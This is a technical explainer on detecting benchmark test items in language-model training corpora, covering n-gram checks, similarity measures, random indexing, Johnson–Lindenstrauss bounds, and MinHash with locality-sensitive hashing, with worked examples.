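# Finding benchmark test items in training corpora with random projection and locality-sensitive hashing

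## What is benchmark contamination, and what would a sketch of the corpus have to find?

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a corpus, a collection of web pages, books, code and other documents that can run to trillions of words. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. Most benchmarks are public and most training text comes from the public web, so test items tend to end up in training corpora. Contamination is the presence of benchmark test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Decontamination means searching the training data for test items and removing what matches.

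A benchmark score matters because the test questions stand in for all the others of their kind. Suppose a model solves a share p of new problems and a share q of problems from its training data, and a fraction c of the test has leaked. The expected score is then (1 − c)p + cq, which is too high by c(q − p). With p = 0.60, q = 0.95 and c = 0.20, the score is 0.67, seven percentage points too high. A longer test reduces the random error but leaves this bias unchanged. Because c differs between models, contamination can also make rankings wrong. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a benchmark score as a claim about capability, but when a test is contaminated, part of the score reflects what the model has memorised.

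How far q rises above p depends a good deal on how many copies of the test set are in the corpus. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) varied this number for MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, while at around 100 copies scores jumped to the maximum. A single copy may therefore have little effect, but it would be rash to assume so. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software and reports that every leading model tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. Models that had trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it.

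### How test items get into the corpus

The technical report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models, names three routes to contamination: web pages that quote benchmark items, public datasets that include a benchmark's test questions, and synthetic data generated from benchmark problems.

The web route is the best documented. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of text and looked up 24 benchmarks in it. Some items, such as the competition problems in AIME-2024, were already on the web when the benchmark's makers collected them. Other benchmarks or online quizzes had reused questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Papers and blogs had quoted items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as examples.

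Xu and colleagues called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the corpus. They found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus with text up to 2022. The newer AIME-2024 was clean in the older corpora, but three of its 30 problems were dirty in a crawl from January 2025. Of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had both question and answer in the corpus just as in the benchmark, and another 10.9% had only the question. *Gaperon* (2025) traces MMLU questions and answers from a website into DCLM and then into the training mix of OLMo 2, an open model.

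A public dataset can bring a whole test set into the training data at once. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in data for the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3. The model's developers reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

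Synthetic data is harder to check for contamination, because a model given a benchmark problem can reproduce it in new wording. The volume is also large, at about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for K2-Horizon. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, add that contamination can also occur after a model's release, when people's conversations with it expose benchmark items.

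### Measuring how much two texts share

Text A is an invented test item: "A baker makes forty loaves and sells half of them. How many are left?" Text B is an invented line from a web page: "Puzzle of the week: a baker makes forty loaves and sells half of them, how many remain?"

The usual first step is to cut both texts into shingles, also called n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Several early studies of near-duplicate web pages used runs of five words, according to *b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (2009), but three is more convenient for sentences this short. Ignoring case and punctuation, A has 14 words and therefore 12 shingles, from "a baker makes" to "many are left". B has 17 words and 15 shingles. They share ten shingles, so together they have 12 + 15 − 10 = 17 distinct ones.

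Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in both texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 10/17 ≈ 0.59

Containment is the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other, so it has a direction:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

In the other direction, C(B in A) is 10/15, or about 0.67. Jaccard similarity penalises a difference in size, which *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) gives as the reason for using containment. If somebody pastes A unchanged into a page of 3,000 words with no repeated shingles, the containment of A in the page is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 12/2,998, or about 0.004.

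Cosine similarity needs vectors. Give every possible shingle a coordinate, and write 1 where a text has the shingle and 0 where it doesn't. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(A, B) = 10 / (√12 × √15) ≈ 0.75

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, which here means texts that share no shingles. The vectors can use any coordinates. Using plain word counts instead of shingles gives about 0.80 for the same pair, because word order no longer matters. The coordinates can also come from an embedding, a vector that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

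### The forms a leaked item can take

B is a mild case. The same test item could sit in a corpus in at least six forms:

| Form | What the training data holds | Shingles of A found (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | A itself, as a short document | 12 |
| Lightly edited | B, with "remain" for "are left" | 10 |
| Embedded in a long page | A itself, somewhere in 3,000 words of exercises | 12 |
| Paraphrased | "Forty loaves come out of an oven, and half find buyers. What remains?" | 0 |
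| Translated | "Un boulanger fait quarante pains et en vend la moitié. Combien en reste-t-il ?" | 0 |
| Same task, new story | "Sixty birds sit on a wire and half fly off. How many stay?" | 0 |

Semantic duplicates are training texts that pose the same task as a test item, or one that covers it, in different words, language or code. Spiesberger and colleagues give a real example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The corpus contained a function with a different name that does this recursively, while the benchmark's solution uses a stack. Training on such duplicates can also raise scores.

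At its broadest, contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. That condition is demanding for a hard programming problem, but a large part of all the arithmetic exercises on the web would meet it for the baker problem.

Leaks can also be partial. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) separates leaks of the input alone (the question) from leaks of the input with its label (the question and its answer). A corpus may also contain the passage for a reading test but none of the questions.

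A detector can be graded on recall, the share of true matches that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported matches that are true. Precision is easier to check because you can read a sample of the reported matches. About 1% of the items that Xu and colleagues flagged in DCLM-baseline were false alarms, typically very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a test item that also appears in an unrelated dialogue. Measuring recall requires a count of the leaks that the detector missed, and nobody has that count for a web-scale corpus. Recall therefore has to be estimated by planting test items or running a second, stronger search.

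### The 13-gram check of GPT-3

Systematic checking at this scale more or less starts with OpenAI's GPT-3, though GPT-2's developers had measured overlap in runs of eight words a year earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) lowercased the text, stripped punctuation, and searched the training data for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test or development set. They cut out each match along with a window of 200 characters around it, discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped any document that the cuts split into more than ten pieces. At first they had removed the whole document for a single match, but this could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia-based test quoted one line of it. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, since most were legal boilerplate or stock phrases.

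Then a bug made the filter fail on long documents, and retraining was too expensive, so Brown and colleagues cleaned the tests instead. They marked a test item as dirty if it shared a run of N words with any training document. N was between 8 and 13, depending on the length of the benchmark's items, and smaller for a few synthetic word puzzles. They then compared the score on the clean items with the score on all items. The difference was negligible on most benchmarks, even though the check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks.

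That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the check had poor precision on some benchmarks. It flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the corpus contained the source passage and none of the questions. The researchers also noted a second weakness in the comparison, which is that clean items may be easier or harder than dirty ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was three points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so they suspected a statistical bias and marked the result with an asterisk. They did the same for Winograd, a test of pronoun reference, after finding 132 of its problems in the training data in a different format.

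The check can also miss real leaks. A and B share a run of 12 words, from "a baker" to "how many", so a 13-word rule misses the leak by one word. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes that n-gram overlap is simple and fast, but that small differences raise its rate of misses. The audit in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still uses runs of 13 words, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses runs of 13 tokens.

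Any search of this kind requires access to the corpus, which only the developer has for most released models. Tests that examine the model itself don't need the corpus. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes one that checks whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to a benchmark's items in their published order than in shuffled orders. However, such tests can't identify which document leaked the items.

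### Why a sketch, and why a stream

Loosening the match brings back the problem of too many comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a corpus of 9.7 billion documents after three rounds of removing duplicates, or roughly 10 billion. Comparing each of 10,000 test items with every document takes 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ comparisons. At a million per second, one processor needs a little over three years, and a thousand processors need 28 hours. But the item may be buried in a long page. If each page has 1,000 places where the item could start, the count rises to 10¹⁷, and the thousand processors also need a little over three years. Each new benchmark adds more comparisons.

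We can find exact runs of words by putting all the shingles of the test items in a lookup table, then reading each document once and looking up its shingles, since equal shingles land in the same place in the table. A shingle with one changed word lands somewhere else, so this method misses near matches. It also requires the test items to exist before the reading starts, and AIME-2024 did not exist when the older corpora were collected.

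An alternative is to keep the whole corpus in searchable form, as Xu and colleagues do for exact matches with an index that takes up about 20 terabytes for 46 terabytes of text. A sketch is a small, lossy summary of data that can still be used to answer certain questions about it approximately. The Bloom filter, which GPT-2's developers used for their overlap study, is a simple example. It is an array of bits that records which shingles have occurred, with no false negatives and a chosen rate of false positives. Other sketches estimate similarity. Computing exact Jaccard similarity takes a lot of computation for long documents because it means checking every shingle of both, so the methods that *LSHBloom* (2024) describes replace each document with a short, fixed-length signature and compare the signatures.

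Streaming means reading data once, in order, with memory far smaller than the data. Corpora grow crawl by crawl, and a sketch that can add a new crawl without rereading the old ones takes little compute to update. In principle, we could also use the sketch to check for items from a benchmark released after the corpus was read.

The search can tolerate very few false matches. A method that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would report 100,000 false pairs out of 10¹⁴. If the corpus held 1,000 real leaks and the method found them all, its precision would be about 1%.

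## How can random projection take in new text without growing?

Cosine similarity requires a vector for each text, and the obvious way to store these vectors is in a table of counts with one row per text and one column per shingle. Each new text adds a row, plus a column for every shingle that no earlier text contained. Most runs of several words are rare, so the table keeps gaining columns as the corpus grows. Such tables are also mostly empty. In *An Introduction to Random Indexing*, Sahlgren says that over 99% of the entries in a typical table of words by documents are zeros.

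A standard remedy is singular value decomposition, a factorisation that replaces the columns with a few hundred new ones while losing as little information as possible. It needs the full table at the start, and adding new text properly means redoing the factorisation. It is also slow. *TopSig* (Geva and De Vries, 2011) reports that it took about seven hours on a four-processor workstation for 25,000 Wikipedia articles.

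Random projection multiplies each long vector by a random matrix to get a short vector. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so a developer can skip the analysis and choose the matrix before seeing any text. Random indexing builds the short vectors directly, without first building the big table.

### One index vector per shingle

Kanerva, Kristoferson and Holst (2000) introduced random indexing as a way to model word meaning in *Random Indexing of Text Samples for Latent Semantic Analysis*. Their data covered 79,000 words in 37,600 text samples. They gave each sample a random vector of 1,800 numbers, nearly all zeros, with a few +1s and −1s (four of each, for example). Whenever a word occurred in a sample, they added the sample's vector to that word's row in a table. Each row stayed 1,800 numbers long, however many samples they added.

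To compare texts, we let the rows stand for texts and the columns for words or shingles, much as De Vries, De Vine and Geva do in *Random Indexing K-tree* (2009). The procedure is then:

1. Choose a length d, say 10,000, and keep it for good.
2. Give each shingle an index vector, which is a fixed vector of d numbers with a few +1s and −1s at random positions and zeros elsewhere. The same shingle gets the same index vector wherever it occurs.
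3. Start each text's vector at zero and add the index vector of every shingle in the text.

This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Sandin, Emruli and Sahlgren (2011) calculated in *Incremental dimension reduction of tensors with random index* that with 10,000 dimensions and 20 non-zero entries per vector, 96% of index vectors are exactly perpendicular to any given one. Almost all the others have a dot product of +1 or −1 with it, whereas its dot product with itself is 20.

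The dot product of two texts' vectors, divided by 20, estimates how many shingles the texts share. Each shared shingle adds 20 to the dot product. Each pair of different shingles usually adds nothing, and otherwise adds a small error that is as likely to be negative as positive.

### A new word in eight dimensions

Here is a toy version with d = 8. It uses single words in place of shingles, and each index vector has one +1 and one −1.

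| Word | Index vector |
|---|---|
| baker | (0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) |
| makes | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) |
| loaves | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1) |
| sells | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

Two texts have arrived so far, and adding up their words gives:

- "baker makes loaves": (1, 1, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, −1)
- "baker sells loaves": (0, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 0, −1)

Their dot product is 4. An index vector's dot product with itself is 2, so the estimate is 4/2 = 2 shared words, which is right.

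Then a third text arrives, "baker sells bagels". A table of counts would need a fifth column for "bagels". Random indexing instead draws an index vector for the new word, say (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the third text becomes (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0). This vector has eight numbers like the others, and the vectors for the first two texts don't change.

But the first four words had used all eight positions, so "bagels" had to overlap with at least one of them. Its dot product is +1 with "makes" and −1 with "loaves". When we compare the third text with the first, these errors cancel and the estimate is 1, which is correct. When we compare it with the second, the estimate is 1.5, though the two texts share two words.

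The errors are much smaller at realistic lengths. Nunes, Heddes and colleagues (2023), in *DotHash*, analyse a version whose index vectors have no zeros. They show that the estimate is right on average and that its variance is

(|A||B| + |A ∩ B|² − 2|A ∩ B|) / d

The baker problem from the previous section (text A) has 12 shingles, its lightly edited copy from a web page (text B) has 15, and the two share ten. The estimate of the number of shared shingles has variance (180 + 100 − 20)/d = 260/d. At d = 10,000 the standard deviation is 0.16, so the estimate will typically fall between 9.8 and 10.2. If the program also stores each text's shingle count, it can calculate Jaccard similarity and containment from the same estimate.

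### Why updating and merging are exact

QasemiZadeh (2015), in *Random Indexing Revisited*, shows that adding index vectors is the same as multiplying the table of counts by a random matrix. Call the table F and stack the index vectors r₁, r₂, … as the rows of a matrix R. A text whose counts are x = (x₁, x₂, …) has the short vector

xR = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + …

which is just the sum of its index vectors, each added as often as its shingle occurs. For "baker sells bagels", with the columns in the order baker, makes, loaves, sells, bagels, the counts are (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the product picks out and adds the three right rows of R.

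A word that first appears in a later text adds a column to F and a row to R. All earlier texts have a zero in the new column, and zero times the new row is zero, so their short vectors are still correct for the bigger table.

The map is linear, meaning that (x + y)R = xR + yR. If two machines each project half of a long document, adding their vectors gives exactly the vector that one machine would have produced from the whole. Subtraction also works, as Sandin, Emruli and Sahlgren (2016) note in *Random indexing of multidimensional data*, so a developer can remove a deleted passage by subtracting its vector. Merging adds no error beyond that of the projection itself.

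The two machines miss any shingle that straddles the break between their halves unless the halves overlap by a few words. A shingle that occurs in both halves is added to the sum twice, whereas Jaccard similarity and containment count it once. Scaling a vector to length 1 and keeping only its signs (as SimHash does) are both nonlinear, so these steps have to wait until after the merge.

The machines also have to use the same index vectors. A shared lookup table would ensure this, but it would grow with every new shingle. For 10 billion distinct shingles with ten non-zero positions each, at two bytes per position, it would take 200 gigabytes. In *Random Indexing Re-Hashed*, Velldal replaces the table with a few hash functions, one for each non-zero entry. Each function maps a shingle to a position in the vector. Half the functions place a +1 there and the other half a −1. The machines then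 need to share only the functions' seeds, so the storage for index vectors doesn't grow as new shingles arrive.

### How long do the vectors have to be?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a length that is enough for any collection of n texts. Choose an error ε between 0 and 1. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove that if

d ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

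then there is a map f to d dimensions such that, for every pair of points u and v in the collection,

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

So the projection preserves every squared distance to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The bound on d depends on the number of texts but not on the number of shingles, so it is the same however many columns the table of counts would have had.

scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a widely used machine-learning library, computes the bound and gives the values in the top row of this table. The bottom row applies the same formula to 10 billion texts, roughly the size of the Olmo 3 corpus.

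| Number of texts | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 663 | 11,841 | 1,112,658 |
| 10 billion | 1,105 | 19,736 | 1,854,430 |

Having 10,000 times as many texts makes the vectors only two-thirds longer, because their length d depends on the logarithm of the number of texts n. Greater precision lengthens them far more. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies d by about 94.

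These errors can make a text look only slightly similar to a test item with which it shares no shingles. If all the original vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so texts with no shingles in common have a cosine of 0 and a squared distance of 2. With ε = 0.1, the projected squared distance is between 1.8 and 2.2, and a cosine computed from it is between −0.1 and 0.1. This holds for all pairs among the 10 billion texts at once, which matters because, with so many pairs, false matches would outnumber real ones even at a tiny error rate.

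A much looser ε might be enough to detect near copies. Texts A and B have a cosine of 0.75. With ε = 0.5, the estimate for them is at least 0.61, while the estimate for texts with nothing in common is at most 0.5. A cutoff of 0.6 would separate the two cases with only 1,105 dimensions. But texts that share some stock phrases are in between, and at this precision many of them could fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

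The guarantee is too weak for anyone who reads the corpus only once. The proof shows that a random projection distorts a given pair by more than ε with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one is distorted by more than ε is at most 1 − 1/n. A good projection therefore exists, but the proof guarantees only a 1/n chance of drawing one. Dasgupta and Gupta redraw until a projection works, which isn't possible once the text is no longer available. Adding 2 ln(1/δ) to the numerator of the formula for the number of dimensions reduces the chance of any failure to at most δ, by the same argument. For δ = 1% and ε = 0.1, that adds about 2,000 dimensions.

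A better-designed matrix wouldn't reduce the number of dimensions much in the worst case. Larsen and Nelson (2014) show in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* that for some collections every linear map needs on the order of ln(n)/ε² dimensions. A real corpus may need fewer, and QasemiZadeh suggests that a few hundred can be enough for small collections.

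Researchers agree less about how many non-zero entries an index vector should have. QasemiZadeh recommends two or four, because more would make index vectors less likely to be perpendicular. Geva and De Vries got their best search results with one entry in six non-zero, which would be over 1,600 entries at d = 10,000. This choice hardly affects the typical error. Extra non-zero entries make overlaps more frequent, but each overlap contributes less, so the variance per pair of shingles stays at about 1/d.

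The number of non-zero entries affects speed and the rare large errors. Two are surely too few for a web corpus. With d = 10,000, there are only about 100 million ways to place one +1 and one −1, so if the corpus had 10 billion shingles, about a hundred would share each index vector. Two texts containing different shingles with the same index vector would appear to have a shingle in common. There are more than 10¹⁵ ways to place two +1s and two −1s.

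### What still grows

The length of each vector stays fixed, but the number of vectors grows with the corpus because a search needs one per document to identify a particular document. At one byte per number, 10 billion vectors take up about 197 terabytes if each has length 19,736, and 11 terabytes if each has length 1,105. Each new crawl adds to the storage needed in proportion to its size.

A short vector can take more space than the long one it replaces. Velldal points out that a program can store a sparse vector by listing only its non-zero entries, and that projection usually increases their number. Text A has 12 shingles, so its row in the table of counts has 12 non-zero entries. With ten non-zero entries per index vector, its projected vector has up to 120. For a long page with thousands of distinct shingles, the projected vector takes less space because it has only 1,105 numbers.

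The vector length d needed for a given error also increases with the number of texts. At ε = 0.1, each tenfold increase requires about 2,000 more dimensions. Extending the old vectors would mean rereading the old texts, so it makes sense to choose d for the largest corpus the sketch might have to cover. Planning for 100 billion texts instead of 10 billion makes every vector about 10% longer.

### Can a single vector hold the whole corpus?

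Because the vectors add, we could in principle sum the vectors of all the texts and store the whole corpus as one vector of 10,000 numbers, or about 80 kilobytes. We would check a test item by taking one dot product between its vector and this sum. The sum would stay the same size as we added new text, and we could use it to check benchmarks released years later.

*Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (Iscen, Furon and colleagues, 2014) analyses this idea for image search. If every text's vector is scaled to length 1, an exact copy of the test item in the corpus contributes 1 to the dot product. Each unrelated text contributes a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variances of N unrelated texts add up to N/d, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(N/d).

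With a billion texts and d = 10,000, the standard deviation of the noise is √100,000, or about 316. One copy of an item adds a signal of 1, so the item would need nearly a thousand copies in the corpus to stand out by three standard deviations.

Suppose we allow noise of up to 0.2 in such a sum and report a match when the dot product is above 0.5. At that noise limit, about 0.6% of absent items give a false alarm and about 0.6% of present ones are missed. The limit corresponds to N/d = 0.04, so a vector of 10,000 numbers can hold 400 texts, and a billion texts would need a vector of 25 billion numbers. Capacity is proportional to d, so the vector must grow with the number of texts and the sum saves no space in the end. For exact copies, a Bloom filter takes less space, needing only about ten bits per item for a false-positive rate of 1%.

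The problem is worse with real text because the calculation assumes that unrelated texts point in random directions, when in fact they share phrases such as "how many of the". If the average cosine between a test item and an unrelated text is 0.001, a billion texts contribute a million to the dot product. A larger d doesn't remove this contribution, since the overlap would also be there in the full table of counts.

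Iscen and colleagues propose summing the vectors in many small groups. The program compares the query with each sum and then checks the individual vectors in the groups that score high. In the example with 400 texts per group, 10 billion texts make 25 million groups. About 0.6% of these would give false alarms, leaving 62 million individual texts to check for each test item instead of 10 billion. This estimate again assumes exact copies and random directions. In their experiments on collections of up to 100 million images, search became five to ten times faster, with accuracy comparable to the best existing methods. The method doesn't save storage, because the second step still needs the individual vectors and the sums take up additional space.

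### Weights that depend on the whole corpus

So far every shingle has counted equally. That seems wasteful, because sharing "makes forty loaves" is much better evidence of a leak than sharing "how many are". Search engines deal with this by weighting terms. In the common scheme tf-idf, a term's weight is its frequency in the text multiplied by its inverse document frequency,

idf = ln(number of texts in the corpus / number of texts that contain the term)

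Random indexing can use such weights by multiplying each index vector by its weight before adding it. Nunes and colleagues multiply by the square root of the idf, so that each shared shingle adds its idf to the dot product. On 1.3 million scholarly documents, they ranked duplicates slightly better this way than with MinHash, a hashing method that treats all shingles alike (0.629 against 0.625 on their measure). But their vectors had 10,000 numbers and the MinHash sketches only 128, and they didn't test unweighted vectors, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

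Idf weights cause a problem because they change as the corpus grows. Suppose only one of the first 1,000 texts contains a certain shingle. Its idf is then ln(1,000), or 6.9. If 10,000 texts contain it when the corpus reaches a million, its idf is ln(100), or 4.6. Early vectors therefore give the shingle a weight of 6.9, and recent ones give it 4.6. To correct the early vectors, a program would have to subtract 2.3 times the shingle's index vector from the vector of each text that contains it. But a sum of thousands of index vectors doesn't show which shingles went into it, so the program would have to go back to the original texts to find the ones that contain the shingle. The same problem arises between machines if each computes the weights from its own part of the corpus. Their vectors can still be added, but the total is not what one machine would have computed from the whole corpus.

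TopSig, the search system that Geva and De Vries built on random indexing, uses a similar weight. A term's weight is the logarithm of its frequency in the document divided by its frequency in the whole collection, or zero if that logarithm is negative. When a new document arrives, TopSig updates the collection's statistics and encodes the document with the current weights. Older documents keep their old weights until TopSig re-indexes the whole collection, which it does periodically. Geva and De Vries argue that a new document barely changes the statistics of a large collection, and that re-indexing is quick. They could index the 2.7 million articles of the English Wikipedia (50 gigabytes) in under 15 minutes on one PC.

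The argument is weaker for a training corpus. A single document may change little, but a new crawl brings in billions of words at once, including names and phrases that didn't exist before. When a new benchmark comes out, its questions are rare at first and get high weights. As copies spread, the weights fall, and early and late copies of the same question end up with different vectors. Re-indexing 46 terabytes of text would take nine or ten days at the speed Geva and De Vries report. A large developer could manage that, but only if it still had all the text, and the sketch was supposed to make rereading unnecessary.

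The simplest solution is to omit the weights, so that each document's vector depends only on that document. Geva and De Vries found that TopSig did "quite respectably" on raw counts, though they call this evidence anecdotal. A compromise is to estimate the weights once from a large sample and freeze them, with a default for shingles that the sample didn't contain. The map is then linear again and merging is exact, but the weights slowly go out of date.

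## How does locality-sensitive hashing find similar texts without comparing them all?

With random indexing, each comparison takes little computation, but a search for one test item still has to compare it with the vectors of all 10 billion documents. A lookup table avoids this only for exact copies. It uses an ordinary hash function to turn each text into a number, and changing a single word produces an unrelated number.

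Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses hash functions under which similar texts are more likely to collide (get the same number) than dissimilar ones. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, defines an LSH scheme as a family of hash functions from which we draw a function h at random, such that for any two items x and y

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = sim(x, y)

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. The probability comes from the draw of h. Once we have drawn h, two given texts either collide or don't, so it takes many hash functions to tell a similarity of 0.8 from one of 0.6. An older definition by Indyk and Motwani is looser. It requires only that pairs above some high similarity collide with at least a certain probability, and that pairs below some low similarity collide with at most a smaller one.

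Some similarity measures, such as the overlap coefficient, have no family of hash functions that meets Charikar's definition. The overlap coefficient is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of shingles in the smaller text. For a test item and a longer page, it equals the containment of the item in the page. Suppose a page quotes two unrelated test items in full. Its overlap with each item is 1, so it would have to collide with both every time. The two items would then always collide with each other, although their similarity is 0. Jaccard similarity doesn't have this problem, and it has a simple family of hash functions.

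### MinHash: keeping the smallest hash value

MinHash grew out of work on near-duplicate pages for the AltaVista search engine. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* reports a test on more than 30 million web pages, in which 12.3 million fell into clusters of identical or similar pages at a Jaccard similarity cutoff of 0.5.

To compute a MinHash value, a program hashes each of a text's shingles to a random-looking number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two texts get the same value equals their Jaccard similarity J. For example, the baker problem (text A) and its lightly edited copy (text B) have 17 distinct three-word shingles between them, of which they share 10. Each of the 17 is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two values match only if that shingle is one of the shared 10, so the chance of a match is 10/17, which is J.

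- If the smallest number belongs to one of the ten shared shingles, it is the minimum for both texts, and their values agree.
- If it belongs to one of the other seven, only one text contains that shingle. The other text's minimum is larger, so the values differ.

The probability of agreement is therefore 10/17, which is J. This holds if no two shingles get the same number, which is nearly always true when the hash values are long enough.

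A small example uses four hash functions and treats each word as a shingle. The three texts are "baker makes loaves" (T1), "baker sells loaves" (T2) and "baker sells bagels" (T3).

| Function | baker | makes | loaves | sells | bagels | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
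| h₄ | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

T1 and T2 agree on two of the four functions, which gives an estimated similarity of 0.5. This matches their true similarity, since they share two of four distinct words. T1 and T3 agree on one function, which gives an estimate of 0.25, while their true similarity is 0.2.

A text's signature is the list of its MinHash values. With k hash functions, the share of positions where two signatures agree equals the texts' Jaccard similarity J on average, with variance J(1 − J)/k. For A and B and signatures of 112 values, the standard deviation is just under 0.05.

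A program can compute a signature in one pass by keeping the smallest number so far for each function. If two machines each read half of a document, the program can merge their signatures by taking the smaller of the two values for each function. The result is exact, except that it misses any shingles that straddle the break. A shingle that occurs in both halves still counts once, whereas random indexing would add it twice. However, a deleted passage can't be subtracted from a signature, because the signature doesn't record the second-smallest number for each function.

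### Bands and candidate pairs

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still too many pairs to compare them all. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, solves this by cutting each signature into b bands of r values and filing the text b times, once under the contents of each band. Two texts become a candidate pair if all r values agree in at least one band. To search for a test item, the program computes the item's bands and retrieves the texts filed under them. This takes b lookups regardless of how many texts there are, plus the time to examine the candidates.

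Because the values come from separate hash functions, the probability that two texts become a candidate pair follows in four steps:

1. All r values in a given band agree with probability J^r.
2. At least one value in that band differs with probability 1 − J^r.
3. Every one of the b bands has a difference with probability (1 − J^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

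*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) used 14 bands of eight values to measure how much a corpus of German academic web pages overlaps with other German corpora. Two texts with J = 0.8 match on a given band with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. They match on none of the 14 bands with probability 0.832¹⁴, or about 0.08, so the pair becomes a candidate 92% of the time. The table compares this setting with three others.

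| Bands × values per band | J = 0.3 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 8 | 0.1% | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 28 × 8 | 0.2% | 10% | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 28 × 4 | 20% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 7 × 16 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 76% |

The probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against J, and it rises most steeply near J = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 for 14 bands of eight. Adding bands raises the whole curve because each pair gets more chances to match, while adding values to each band lowers it because a match becomes harder. When the total is fixed at 112 values, as in three of the four rows, changing b and r mostly shifts the curve left or right. A sharper cutoff at the same place requires more hash values.

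A and B have only an 18% chance of becoming a candidate pair at 14 × 8. With the five-word shingles that Idahl and colleagues use, the chance falls to 9%, because A and B share eight of 15 distinct shingles, which lowers J to 0.53. Longer shingles are more sensitive to small edits because, as Broder notes, changing one word affects as many shingles as a shingle has words.

With three-word shingles, the 28 × 4 setting has a 97% chance of catching the pair, but it also produces far more false candidates than the 14 × 8 setting. Comparing 10,000 test items with 10 billion documents gives 10¹⁴ pairs. If each unrelated pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.01, the 14 × 8 setting would produce 0.14 false candidates on average, and the 28 × 4 setting would produce 28 million.

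### Why candidates need an exact check

The curve has no sharp cutoff, so pairs well below the intended similarity also become candidates. To measure how often this happens, Idahl and colleagues sampled 53,490 MinHash candidate pairs whose texts were not identical after normalisation and computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each. The share that reached 0.8 ranged from 19% to 67% across six comparisons between corpora.

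This is less surprising if moderately similar pairs are more common than very similar ones. Suppose a corpus has ten pairs at J = 0.6 for every pair at J = 0.8. The 14 × 8 setting passes 21% of the pairs at 0.6 and 92% of the pairs at 0.8, so it passes an average of 2.1 pairs at 0.6 for every 0.92 pairs at 0.8. Only 30% of the candidates would have a similarity of 0.8.

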